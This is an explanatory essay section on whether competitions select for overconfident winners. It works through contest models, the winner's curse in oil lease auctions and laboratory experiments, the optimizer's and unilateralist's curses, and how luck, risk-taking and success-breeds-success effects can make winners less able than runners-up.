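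The bias can even be profitable, because it commits the contestant to a large stake and the rivals respond by staking less. If the prize is $90 and all five contestants are rational, each stakes $14.40 and makes $3.60 on average. If one contestant wrongly thinks their effort counts double, the others each reduce their stake to $13, and the overconfident contestant makes $4.70. This works only if the rivals know about the bias. Otherwise they keep staking $14.40, and the overconfident contestant still wins 28% of the time but makes only $2.90. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, following Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), assume that all contestants know about each other's biases but think their own beliefs are correct.

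Overconfidence also keeps weak contestants competing. In a model by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, contestants of low ability who wrongly believe they are as able as their rational rivals work less than those rivals and win less often. Suppose one contestant is half as able as each of two others. If all three judged their abilities correctly, the weak contestant would make no effort. If the weak contestant instead believes all three are equally able, their chance of winning in the model is 18%, against 41% for each of the others.

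### Who enters

The first premise, that bold people enter contests more often, is easier to show. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that when potential contestants are equally able and equally overconfident, more of them enter as their overconfidence increases. Overconfidence may also lead everyone to stake more, but the higher chance of winning that each contestant expects always outweighs this.

Suppose the prize is $90 and anyone who stays out can earn $10 elsewhere. If everyone is rational, three people enter. Each stakes $20 and wins a third of the time, for an average profit of $10. A fourth entrant would lower that profit below $10. If each person thinks their own effort counts double, five enter. Each still stakes $20 and expects to win a third of the time, but wins only a fifth of the time and loses $2 on average. Together they spend $100 on a prize worth $90, which rational contestants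 never do in this model.

A rational person has no reason to join those five. A first dollar staked against their $100 buys roughly a 1% chance of winning $90, which is worth about 90 cents. In general, rational people stay out of this contest when the overconfident entrants together stake more than the prize is worth. Five such entrants do this if they think their effort counts between about 1.5 and 10.5 times as much as it really does. Above that range, they reduce their stakes so much that rational people can profit by entering again.

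The winner in this example is certain to be overconfident because only the overconfident enter, even though overconfidence gives none of the five an advantage over the others.

### Tournaments and less able favourites

In a rank-order tournament, moderate overconfidence can help even against a single rival. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show in their earlier paper that an overconfident player of normal ability chooses effort a₁ so that

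λg(λa₁ − a₂)R = c′(a₁)

where c′ is the cost of one more unit of effort and g, a bell-shaped curve, measures how likely one more unit of output is to decide the result. The bias appears twice. The λ at the front raises effort, because the player thinks each unit adds more output than it does. The λ inside the brackets lowers effort, because the player thinks they are ahead and that the result is less likely to be close. The top of a bell curve is nearly flat, so a small imagined lead hardly matters and the first effect prevails. A large imagined lead reverses the result.

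Suppose the prize is $1,000, a units of effort cost 1.25a² dollars, and the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 units. Two equally able, rational players would each exert 8 units of effort. If one player thinks their own effort counts double, that player exerts 11.7 units against the rival's 7.8 and wins 58% of the time. If they think it counts tenfold, they exert only 5.4 units and win 45% of the time. Overconfidence raises the player's chance of winning above 50% until they overestimate the effect of their effort by a factor of about 5.7.

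Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that a less able player can become the favourite this way, which bears on the third premise. In the same example, a player with 90% of the rival's ability wins 47% of the time if both are rational, but 55% if the less able player believes they are twice as able as they are. A player with less than two-thirds of the rival's ability cannot become the favourite in this example, however overconfident they are. Overconfidence can also hurt an abler player, who may be so sure of winning that they work too little and the less able rival becomes the favourite.

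In tournaments too, the effect of overconfidence depends on what the player misjudges. Jacober and Santos-Pinto assume that an overconfident player imagines a fixed head start instead of overrating each unit of effort. This imagined head start doesn't make extra effort look more productive, so greater overconfidence always reduces effort if the players' choice of risk stays the same.

### Contests with several rounds

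Overconfident people may try hardest in the early rounds of a contest. *Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Chen and Santos-Pinto, 2024) models a knockout between four equally able players, one of whom overrates the effect of their own effort. In the final, this player works less than a rational opponent, as in the two-player contests above. In the semifinal, the player also has a reason to work harder, because they overrate their chance of winning the final and therefore the value of reaching it.

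The player may therefore be the most likely of the four to win the knockout, but only if effort affects the result enough, the champion's prize is much larger than the runner-up's, and the bias is small. In one of Chen and Santos-Pinto's examples, the champion's prize is nine times the runner-up's. By their formulas, a player who overrates the effect of their effort by 10% wins the semifinal 58% of the time and the final 48% of the time, which gives them a 28% chance of winning the knockout. The semifinal opponent has a 21% chance, and the other two have 25% each. A player who overrates the effect sevenfold has only a 12% chance.

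Chen and Santos-Pinto suggest that this may help explain why firms promote overconfident managers to chief executive. If the top job pays far more than those below it, moderately overconfident managers may work longer hours early in their careers, but they would then put in less effort in the last round.

Winning may also make people more overconfident. Krähmer (2007), whose model Santos-Pinto summarises, considers a repeated contest in which players gradually learn how able they are. A player who overrates their relative ability tends to try harder and so wins more often, which raises their confidence further. A player who underrates it becomes discouraged, and their confidence falls. Two players who start with slightly different beliefs could end up as a confident winner and an unconfident loser. This complicates the fifth premise, that the winner's boldness preceded the victory, because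 confidence measured afterwards would be partly a cause of success and partly an effect.

### Overconfidence and risk

Jacober and Santos-Pinto found that overconfident players may take less risk than rational ones, depending on the size of the bias. In their numerical example, the standard deviation of a player's luck is 2 under the safe strategy and 4 under the risky one. Both players choose the safe strategy once each overrates their own output by about one unit. They then work harder than rational players would, until the bias reaches 3.3 units. Beyond that, they imagine such large leads that they work less.

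When only one of two equally able players is overconfident, that player never takes more risk than the rational one, and may take less. The overconfident player also works less and, if luck is normally distributed, wins less often. An observer who assumes that the player taking more risk is the overconfident one could therefore be wrong.

Underestimating risk can help a contestant win. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, study risk-averse managers competing to become chief executive. The overconfident managers underestimate how risky their projects are, a form of overprecision, so they accept projects that an equally risk-averse rational manager would refuse. Their results are therefore more extreme, and the manager with the best results wins the promotion.

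In the earlier example of ten equally able contestants, five doubled the standard deviation of their results, and the winner came from those five about 78% of the time. Overconfident managers gain the same kind of advantage if their rational rivals refuse the riskier projects, perhaps because a bad result would hurt the rivals' pay and reputation. A contest therefore selects for this kind of overconfidence only when a contestant with a bad result loses something besides the prize.

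In Goel and Thakor's model, a board that wants to maximise the firm's value deliberately promotes overconfident managers more often than rational ones. A chief executive who dislikes risk may turn down investments that would benefit shareholders, and some overconfidence offsets this. Too much overconfidence leads to investments that destroy value, and overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. The board therefore fires chief executives who are excessively diffident or excessively overconfident, so the overconfidence that may help a manager win the job can also lead to dismissal if it is extreme enough.

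### How overconfidence could evolve

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, ask whether natural selection would remove overconfidence or spread it. In their model, two individuals find a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which lowers each one's payoff by c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each individual claims the resource if they think they are the stronger. They misjudge their rival's strength by an error ε, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and add a bias k to the estimate of their own strength, where k is positive for overconfident individuals. The fittest types then spread through the population.

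The population becomes entirely overconfident, with k = ε, if

r/c > 3/2

In a population where everyone else is overconfident, an overconfident type (k = ε) and a diffident type (k = −ε) differ only when the rivals' strengths are within 2ε of each other. Let D be the chance that an individual is stronger than its rival by less than 2ε, which equals the chance that it is weaker by less than 2ε.

The overconfident type always claims the resource when it is stronger, and half the time when it is slightly weaker. It never misses a resource it could win, but it fights with probability D. The diffident type never claims when it is weaker, and claims only half the time when it is slightly stronger. It fights with probability D/4, but with probability D/2 it misses a resource it could have won. Diffidence therefore saves 3Dc/4 in fighting costs and loses Dr/2 in resources. Overconfidence is better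 if r/2 exceeds 3c/4, or equivalently if r/c exceeds 3/2.

If a fight costs each side $100, overconfidence takes over when the resource is worth more than $150, and a purely diffident population is stable when it is worth less than $33. In between, a mixture of overconfident and diffident types can persist, and accurate types can also form a stable population if errors are small. In simulations with normally distributed errors, overconfidence can spread even when a fight costs more than the resource is worth, because the threshold is only about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. The threshold falls to 0.45 if winners bear only a fifth of the losers' costs. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias, and overconfidence has no advantage without any uncertainty.

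This result supports the selection claim less than it seems to. Overconfidence spreads, but once everyone is overconfident, the stronger rival in the main model always claims the resource and gets it. Overconfident individuals can win the resource over stronger rivals only while some of those rivals are too cautious to claim it.

The result does not require a false belief either. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals claim a resource whenever they think they are stronger, so they cannot weigh its value against the harm from a fight. Someone who judged their own strength accurately and could weigh the two would also claim a valuable resource from a slightly stronger-looking rival, since the rival might be weaker than they look or might give way. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their rule makes individuals behave as if they were calculating the value of a risky choice. They argue that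 evolution may have favoured the bias because it is a simpler way to reach the same decision.

The model also leaves out bluffing, because nobody in it can see how confident a rival is. Johnson and Fowler suggest that bluffing may be a further advantage of overconfidence. They cite the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and an argument by Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) that bluffs are more likely among animals that can seriously injure each other, because calling a bluff is dangerous. But a bluff is useless against a rival who is equally convinced of winning and will not back down.

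Finally, the condition depends on how much contestants lose by fighting. Johnson and Fowler warn that a bias that helped in the past may be harmful now if conflict has become more damaging relative to its rewards, and they give war as a possible example. Their model adds up gains and losses over many encounters, so an individual can make up for a lost fight later. If a single defeat can permanently eliminate a contestant, c includes everything the contestant could have won afterwards, and even a very large prize may not satisfy the condition.

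## The winner's curse and the selection of errors

A contestant who overestimates the prize's value stakes more and so is more likely to win, even if they are not generally overconfident and simply guessed too high this time. When a prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much that is, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) distinguishes two versions. In the severe one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the winner may still make a profit, but the prize is worth less than they estimated.

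The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays their bid. Because the losers pay nothing, this is not strictly a contest, but the same selection occurs in any contest where people who value the prize more also stake more.

### The highest of several unbiased estimates

Suppose each bidder's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so nobody tends to guess too high or too low. The errors of n bidders divide this range, which is 2 wide, into n + 1 gaps that average 2/(n + 1) each. The highest error lies one gap below the top, so on average it is

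1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This comes to 1/3 with two bidders, 0.6 with four and 0.8 with nine.

Suppose an oil tract is worth $100 million and companies estimate its value independently, with errors spread evenly from $50 million too low to $50 million too high. The highest of four estimates averages $130 million, and the highest of nine averages $140 million. If four companies each bid $10 million less than their estimate, the winner pays $120 million on average and loses $20 million. The highest of four estimates is too high 15 times out of 16, so the auction almost always selects an overoptimistic estimate, even though no company is overconfident by nature. The company that overrated this tract is as likely as any other to underrate the next one.

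### How a rational bidder corrects

A rational bidder works out what the prize is probably worth if their own estimate turns out to be the highest. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the answer for errors of this kind. If the true value could lie anywhere in a wide range, the prize is worth on average

x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

to a bidder whose estimate x is the highest of n, where ε is the largest possible error. Each of the four oil companies should therefore subtract $30 million from its estimate. A company that bid the result would only break even, so in equilibrium each subtracts about another 2ε/(n + 1), or $20 million. The highest estimate of $130 million then leads to a bid of $80 million, and the winner makes $20 million on average.

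The correction removes the loss but doesn't change the ranking of errors. All four companies subtract the same $50 million, so the one with the largest upward error still wins. But the winner no longer holds a false belief, because its corrected estimate is right on average.

The ranking changes if only some bidders correct. Suppose one of the four companies leaves out the $30 million and subtracts only the $20 million. It then wins 55% of the auctions, and the others win 15% each, but it earns only about $0.35 million per auction, compared with $5 million if it had corrected like the others. Unlike a chance error, a failure to correct can be a lasting weakness of judgment, and here the auction selects for it. This supports the third premise of the selection claim, that an edge of this kind can outweigh better judgment, but only with respect to winning.

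Thaler explains that extra rivals have two opposing effects on how much a bidder should offer. The bidder must offer more to beat them, but is also more likely to have overestimated the prize if it wins. In the oil example, these effects nearly cancel. With nine companies, each should subtract $40 million from its estimate for the curse and about $10 million for profit, again about $50 million in total. Bidders who raise their bids because there are more rivals are therefore making a mistake.

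### Oil leases

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company had won every tract it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They wrote that Gulf of Mexico leases had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. They found that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

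Wide gaps between bids do not prove that anyone overpaid. In the example with four companies, the winning bid averages $20 million more than the second-highest even though all four correct properly. The same caution applies to Walls's finding in *Winner's curse* that winning bids for deep-water tracts in the Gulf between 2010 and 2018 averaged more than double the second-highest bid.

Profits are better evidence, but they depend on the accounting. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, with 62% of the tracts dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions, including a lower discount rate, and concluded that the same sales were profitable. But they also calculated that 12 of 18 companies or consortiums would have made more money by bidding less. By their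 calculations, the median bidder should have cut its bids to 68% of their actual level, and Texaco to 15%.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also found that companies lost money on average on tracts with seven or more bidders. The winner's curse would explain these losses, but they preferred the explanation that companies had underestimated how many rivals they would face. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a company may have adjusted its bid properly for the number it expected. Kagel and Levin also mention the more cynical possibility that oil companies complained of a curse to persuade their rivals to bid less.

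Other evidence suggests that oil companies know about the winner's curse. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, a study of offshore leases, found that companies bid less when more rivals were bidding for a tract of very uncertain value. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) showed that fear of the curse can stop companies from bidding at all.

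### Experiments with coins and estimates

In a laboratory, researchers know what the prize is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 auctions with 419 business students in Boston. The students bid for the value of jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8. They knew how many others they were bidding against, which ranged from 3 to 25. They also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest guess, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

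People underestimated the value on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01. A few extremely high bids account for part of the average winning bid, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the winning bid averaged less than $8.

The students barely corrected for the winner's curse. Those whose 90% range was $1 wider bid only 3 cents less, and the number of rivals made no significant difference to individual bids. Because larger groups contain more extreme estimates, the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents with each extra bidder.

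These students learned nothing about the results until the end. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986), by contrast, bidders saw the true value and everyone's bids and estimates after every auction. All of them had already taken part in at least one such experiment. Before bidding, each received a private estimate and knew how far it could be from the true value. They started with some cash, and anyone who lost it all had to stop.

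| Bidders in each auction | Average profit | Profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

The same people who made money in small groups lost it in large ones, because they bid more aggressively when they had more rivals.

Kagel and Levin also tested the effect of announcing the lowest private estimate. In theory, this should make bidders more confident of the prize's value and raise the price. The price did rise in small groups, but in large ones the announcement lowered the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, when theory predicted a rise of $1.78. This was probably because the announcement led the most optimistic bidders to lower their estimates.

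### Whether experienced bidders learn

Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that the subjects might have been bidding rationally. Nobody could lose more than their cash balance, so a bidder with little left could gamble at the experimenter's expense. Kagel and Levin replied that in auctions with errors of up to $30, a balance of $4.50 was enough to make such overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least that much. In *The Winner's Curse*, Lind and Plott repeated the experiments with subjects who had other income to cover their losses and who agreed to work off any remaining debt. The results were largely the same.

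In their first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, and 40% went bankrupt. Profits later became positive, but not only because bidders learned. Kagel and colleagues (1989) point out in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* that the worst overbidders had gone bankrupt by then. This counts against the fourth premise of the selection claim, that the reckless survive to the end, at least when the same people bid repeatedly with their own money.

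Bidders who do learn seem to learn habits suited to one situation. Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran similar auctions with managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, and the managers did no better than students. The researchers suggest that the managers relied at work on rules of thumb that didn't help in the laboratory. Kagel and Levin's most experienced subjects avoided the worst of the curse but still bid far too aggressively, even though they had received fuller and faster feedback than an oil company, whose staff may have changed jobs before anyone knows how a lease turned out.

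People find the underlying reasoning hard even without rivals. In a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman devised, a company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, who know the value. It is worth 50% more to a buyer, who does not know the value. The owners accept any offer that at least matches their valuation. An offer of $60 succeeds only when the company is worth between $0 and $60 to them, or $30 on average. The company is then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average, yet more than 90% of subjects made one. When 69 business students tried the problem 20 times with feedback and real money, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

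### The optimizer's curse

A person choosing among options can be disappointed for the same reason as the winner of an auction. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

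The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the options' true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in online experiments, where companies overstate a change's benefits if they use the same data to select the change and measure its effect.

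Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. Unlike the correction in the oil example, this can change which option ranks first. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth $100 million on average. Project A's estimate is $110 million, but half the variation in such estimates is due to error. Project B's estimate is $108 million, and only a fifth of the variation is due to error. The corrected values are $105 million for A and $106.4 million for B, so B is the better choice.

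### Optimism that comes from choosing

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, applies similar reasoning to people's beliefs about their own success. His agents are rational but start with different opinions. Each chooses the action they think most likely to succeed, and so tends to choose one whose chances they overestimate.

Suppose two methods each work half the time, and each person independently estimates each method's chance of success at either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. People choose a method they rate at 60% if there is one, which happens three times in four, so on average they expect to succeed 55% of the time. They expect others to succeed only 50% of the time on average, because others choose either method equally often. People are therefore overoptimistic on average and believe they will do better than others, even though their estimates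 were unbiased before they chose.

The selection of errors matters for the first premise, that overconfident people enter contests more often. Contestants may overrate their chances in the contest they chose but be quite accurate about the contests they turned down. Someone who measured their confidence only after entry would mistake an overestimate that results from how they chose the contest for a general trait of overconfidence.

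### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. In one example, a team of scientists has accidentally created a dangerous virus and must decide whether to publish its work. If each scientist decides alone, the work comes out as soon as one of them thinks publication would do more good than harm. The scientist who most underestimates the danger acts first, and the others cannot undo the publication.

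Suppose an action would do net harm of 0.5, and each member of a group estimates its value with an error spread evenly between −1 and 1. A member wrongly thinks the action beneficial if their error is above 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of them acts is 68% with four members and 92% with nine. If the nine voted and followed the majority, the chance that they act would fall to 5%.

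Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore argue that members who care about the common good should be less willing to act alone than their own estimates suggest. This correction does more than the one in an auction, where somebody always wins the oil tract. If every member of the group demands stronger evidence, the group may not act at all. The bias also depends on the rules, since the most pessimistic estimate decides when any one member can veto a good action.

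### Chance errors and lasting traits

None of these four effects requires a stable trait. Chance errors are enough to produce the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse. Van den Steen's effect requires only that people hold different opinions and do not abandon them when they learn that others disagree.

Some contestants may also be habitually optimistic, and the contest will then select partly for that habit. If habitual optimism and chance errors are independent and both normally distributed, the share of the winner's average error that comes from habit is

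variance of habitual optimism / (variance of habitual optimism + variance of chance errors)

Suppose that four bidders' habitual optimism has a standard deviation of $10 million around an average of zero, and their chance errors have a standard deviation of $30 million. On average, the highest estimate is about $33 million too high, but only about $3 million of that comes from habitual optimism and would recur in the winner's next estimate. If the two standard deviations were swapped, about $29 million would recur. An observer who sees only the winning bid cannot tell these cases apart, but could by asking past winners to estimate the value of something new.

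## What winning reveals about ability and judgment

An employer or voter may know little about a contestant except that they won. To judge the winner's likely ability, we have to compare how often able and less able people produce a result that good. This comparison also tests the third premise of the selection claim, that boldness can outweigh differences in ability and judgment.

### Careful and reckless contestants

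Suppose a contest has equal numbers of careful and reckless contestants. Careful contestants' results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Reckless ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so they do worse on average but vary more. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with a result of x is reckless are

odds in the field × (density of x for the reckless) / (density of x for the careful)

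The field has equal numbers of reckless and careful contestants, so the odds that a contestant with result x is reckless equal the ratio of densities, ½ exp[(x − 1)²/2 − x²/8]. This ratio is 1 when 3x² − 8x + 4 = 8 ln 2, which gives x = −0.18 and x = 2.85. A contestant is more likely to be careful between these two values and more likely to be reckless outside them. The probability that a contestant is reckless is 33% at a result of 2, 55% at 3 and 86% at 4.

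Only 3% of careful contestants and 8% of reckless ones get a result above 2.85. But the winner has the best result in the field, and the best of many results is usually extreme. The table shows what happens as the field grows while half of the contestants remain reckless. Ability here means the average result of the winner's type, which is 1 for the careful and 0 for the reckless.

| Contestants | Median winning result | Chance that the winner is reckless | Winner's average ability |
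|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 53% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 90% | 0.10 |

A contestant picked at random has an expected ability of 0.5. In a field of 100, picking at random would therefore select a more able person, on average, than the contest does.

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a similar model of competing firms that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. As in Dekel and Scotchmer's model of inherited gambles, a high average matters less as the number of competitors grows.

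The example assumes that the reckless are less able. If they had the same mean as the careful, a very good result would still be evidence of recklessness, but not of higher or lower ability. The assumption has some support, since weaker contestants have more to gain from gambling. But the careful might also gamble, as the strong contestants in Fang and Noe's model do. If the careful also doubled their standard deviation to 2, they would win 78% of contests among 100 contestants.

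### When a better result always signals more ability

The two versions of the example differ in what statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio condition. A better result always signals more ability if the ratio

(density of x for the able) / (density of x for the less able)

rises steadily with x. When both types have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is exp[(2x − 1)/8], which always rises. When the careful have a standard deviation of 1, it rises at first and then falls, because very high results are nearly all the work of the reckless. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, trace the condition to work by Karlin and Rubin in 1956 and Milgrom in 1981.

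Whether a better result always suggests higher ability depends on how luck is distributed, not just on how much luck there is. If each unit of ability adds the same amount to anyone's result and luck follows the same normal distribution for everyone, a better result always suggests higher ability, though the evidence is weak when luck varies widely.

### Forecasters who call extreme events

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment in a forecaster. Extreme events are rare, so a sensible forecaster seldom predicts one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict one.

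Suppose that inflation averages 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecaster studies the evidence and gets a reading of next year's inflation, with an error that also has a standard deviation of one point. Because the reading is as noisy as inflation itself, the best forecast is halfway between the reading and 2%. A sensible forecaster announces that midpoint, while an overreacting one announces the reading.

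Suppose inflation turns out to be 4.5%, and anything above 4% counts as extreme. The overreacting forecaster predicted an extreme value if the reading was above 4%, which had a 69% chance of happening. The sensible forecaster did so only if the reading was above 6%, which had a 7% chance. If the two types are equally common, there is a 91% chance that someone who called the event correctly is an overreactor. Yet the overreactor's typical error over many years is 1 point, compared with 0.7 for the sensible forecaster.

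Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts. In the laboratory, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors, Denrell said in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). The professional forecasts came from three years of *Wall Street Journal* surveys in which economists predicted interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme events (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

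Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data, and one of the few to expect high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

The investment blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and for its unusual measure. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who more often made extreme forecasts when the outcome was extreme tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The blog objected that this correlation arises mechanically, because people who make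 more extreme forecasts will have larger errors.

The objection is right that the link is mechanical, but that is largely the point. Someone who often makes extreme forecasts collects more hits and more misses, so anyone who counts only the hits will admire the wrong person. The correlation can't show that a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign in someone who rarely makes them. Testing that would require comparing forecasters who made equally many extreme forecasts, and among those the ones with more hits would probably be the better judges. A threshold set as a percentage of the average prediction is also loose when rates are low. If the average prediction is 1%, a forecast of 1.25% counts as extreme.

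An extreme forecast may also be a response to incentives rather than a sign of poor judgment. Denrell says he and Fang chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its forecasters, unlike television pundits, had nothing to gain from making optimistic predictions. But when Mitchell and Pearce studied the panel's interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts, they found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. An independent forecaster might gain more from the publicity of a bold success than they lose from several forgotten failures, and so may knowingly publish a forecast that is not their most accurate one.

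### When the second best are better

Denrell and Liu (2012) describe another way the very top performers can be less able than those just below them. It depends on success breeding success, as when a hit song gets more airtime and so sells more. The strength of this effect varies between settings, and observers do not know how strong it was in any given case. Denrell explains that an extreme result then indicates that the effect was strong rather than that the performer was exceptionally skilled.

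Suppose talented and ordinary singers are equally common and each singer releases ten songs. In half of all markets, every song succeeds or fails independently, with an 80% chance of success for a talented singer and 50% for an ordinary one. In the other half, the first song has those same chances, but every later song has the same outcome as the first. An observer counts a singer's hits without knowing which kind of market the singer was in.

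| Hits out of ten | Chance that the singer is talented |
|---|---|
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 64% |

Nine hits can come only from a market where each song succeeds or fails on its own, so they count as nine separate pieces of evidence, while ten hits usually come from a market where the first song's result decides the rest and so count as only one. For an observer who knew which kind of market it was, more hits would always be a better sign. Ten hits would imply a 99% chance of talent if the songs were independent and 62% if the first song decided the rest.

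*A normative theory of luck* reports results that fit this pattern for 8,297 acts in the American *Billboard* charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to rank between 40 and 45 at best. Those that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. But chart position does not measure musical ability, and the next single's success also depends on luck and promotion.

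Denrell and Liu's later work covers cases in which everyone knows that success breeds success. In these cases, middling results can be misleading. Imagine that a good film sells 60,000 tickets if it opens in many cinemas and 20,000 if it opens in few, while a bad one sells 40,000 or 10,000. A bad film that opens widely then outsells a good film that doesn't. The best seller is still a good film, so the winner deserves the prize and the unfairness falls on contestants further down. Denrell and Liu found a similar pattern in the ratings of action and adventure films, which rose with sales, then fell, then rose again. They found no such dip for dramas, which open in fewer cinemas.

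### Survivors of many rounds

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse* that a long contest gives weak contestants more chances to fail, but whether this makes it better than a short one at finding ability depends on whether luck lasts. They simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

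In one version, each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life, as when a founder gets a good location by chance. If luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rose steadily. If luck came from a distribution with a long tail, in which enormous luck is rare but not negligible, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to the original 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

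All firms in this model take the same risk. Selection always removes the worst performers, and each round of replacement raises the standard for survival, so performance keeps improving even as skill declines. The table shows what share of the firms exceeding a given performance standard are skilled, both when luck is normally distributed and when it follows the simulation's long-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom).

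| Standard for survival | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |

A skilled firm needs luck above 4 to exceed 5, while an unskilled firm needs luck above 5. If luck is normally distributed, luck above 5 is about a hundred times rarer than luck above 4. If luck has a long-tailed distribution, the two are almost equally likely, so one unit of skill makes little difference.

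Denrell and colleagues express the condition with the hazard function,

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

where f(x) is the density of luck and F(x) the chance that luck is at most x. The hazard measures how quickly survivors drop out as the standard rises. When the standard is c, the skilled firms on the edge have luck of c − 1, and the unskilled ones have luck of c. If the hazard rises with x, as for the normal distribution, unskilled firms drop out faster and the skilled share grows. If it eventually falls, skilled firms eventually drop out faster. With the long-tailed luck in the table, raising the standard from 5 to 5.1 eliminates 2.3% of the remaining skilled firms but only 1.9% of the unskilled ones.

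The share of skilled firms also eventually fell in another simulation where luck changed over time, as long as enough firms were replaced each period. In that simulation, each firm's performance changed every period by a new random amount that added to all the earlier ones.

### Repeated independent trials

The decline disappears when firms draw new luck in every period. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of survivors that are skilled then always rises, for any continuous distribution of luck, because each period is a separate test. With the same long-tailed luck as before and a fixed standard of 1, a skilled firm passes half the time and an unskilled one a quarter of the time, so one pass makes the odds of skill 2 to 1. Five passes with new luck each time make the odds 32 to 1, a 97% probability. If luck is permanent, a firm that passes once always passes again, so the odds stay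 at 2 to 1.

Repetition also helps careful contestants beat reckless ones. Suppose the prize goes to the best average over 25 independent rounds. Averaging cuts the standard deviations to 0.2 for the careful and 0.4 for the reckless, while their means remain 1 and 0. The reckless then win only 1% of contests among 100 contestants, compared with 90% with a single round. An average above about 2.05 would still point to a reckless contestant, but almost nobody scores that high.

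Forecasting tournaments with many questions come close to this ideal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, reports that the accuracy of the best forecasters in his tournaments had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next. About 70% of them kept their elite status, so their success was evidently not mostly luck.

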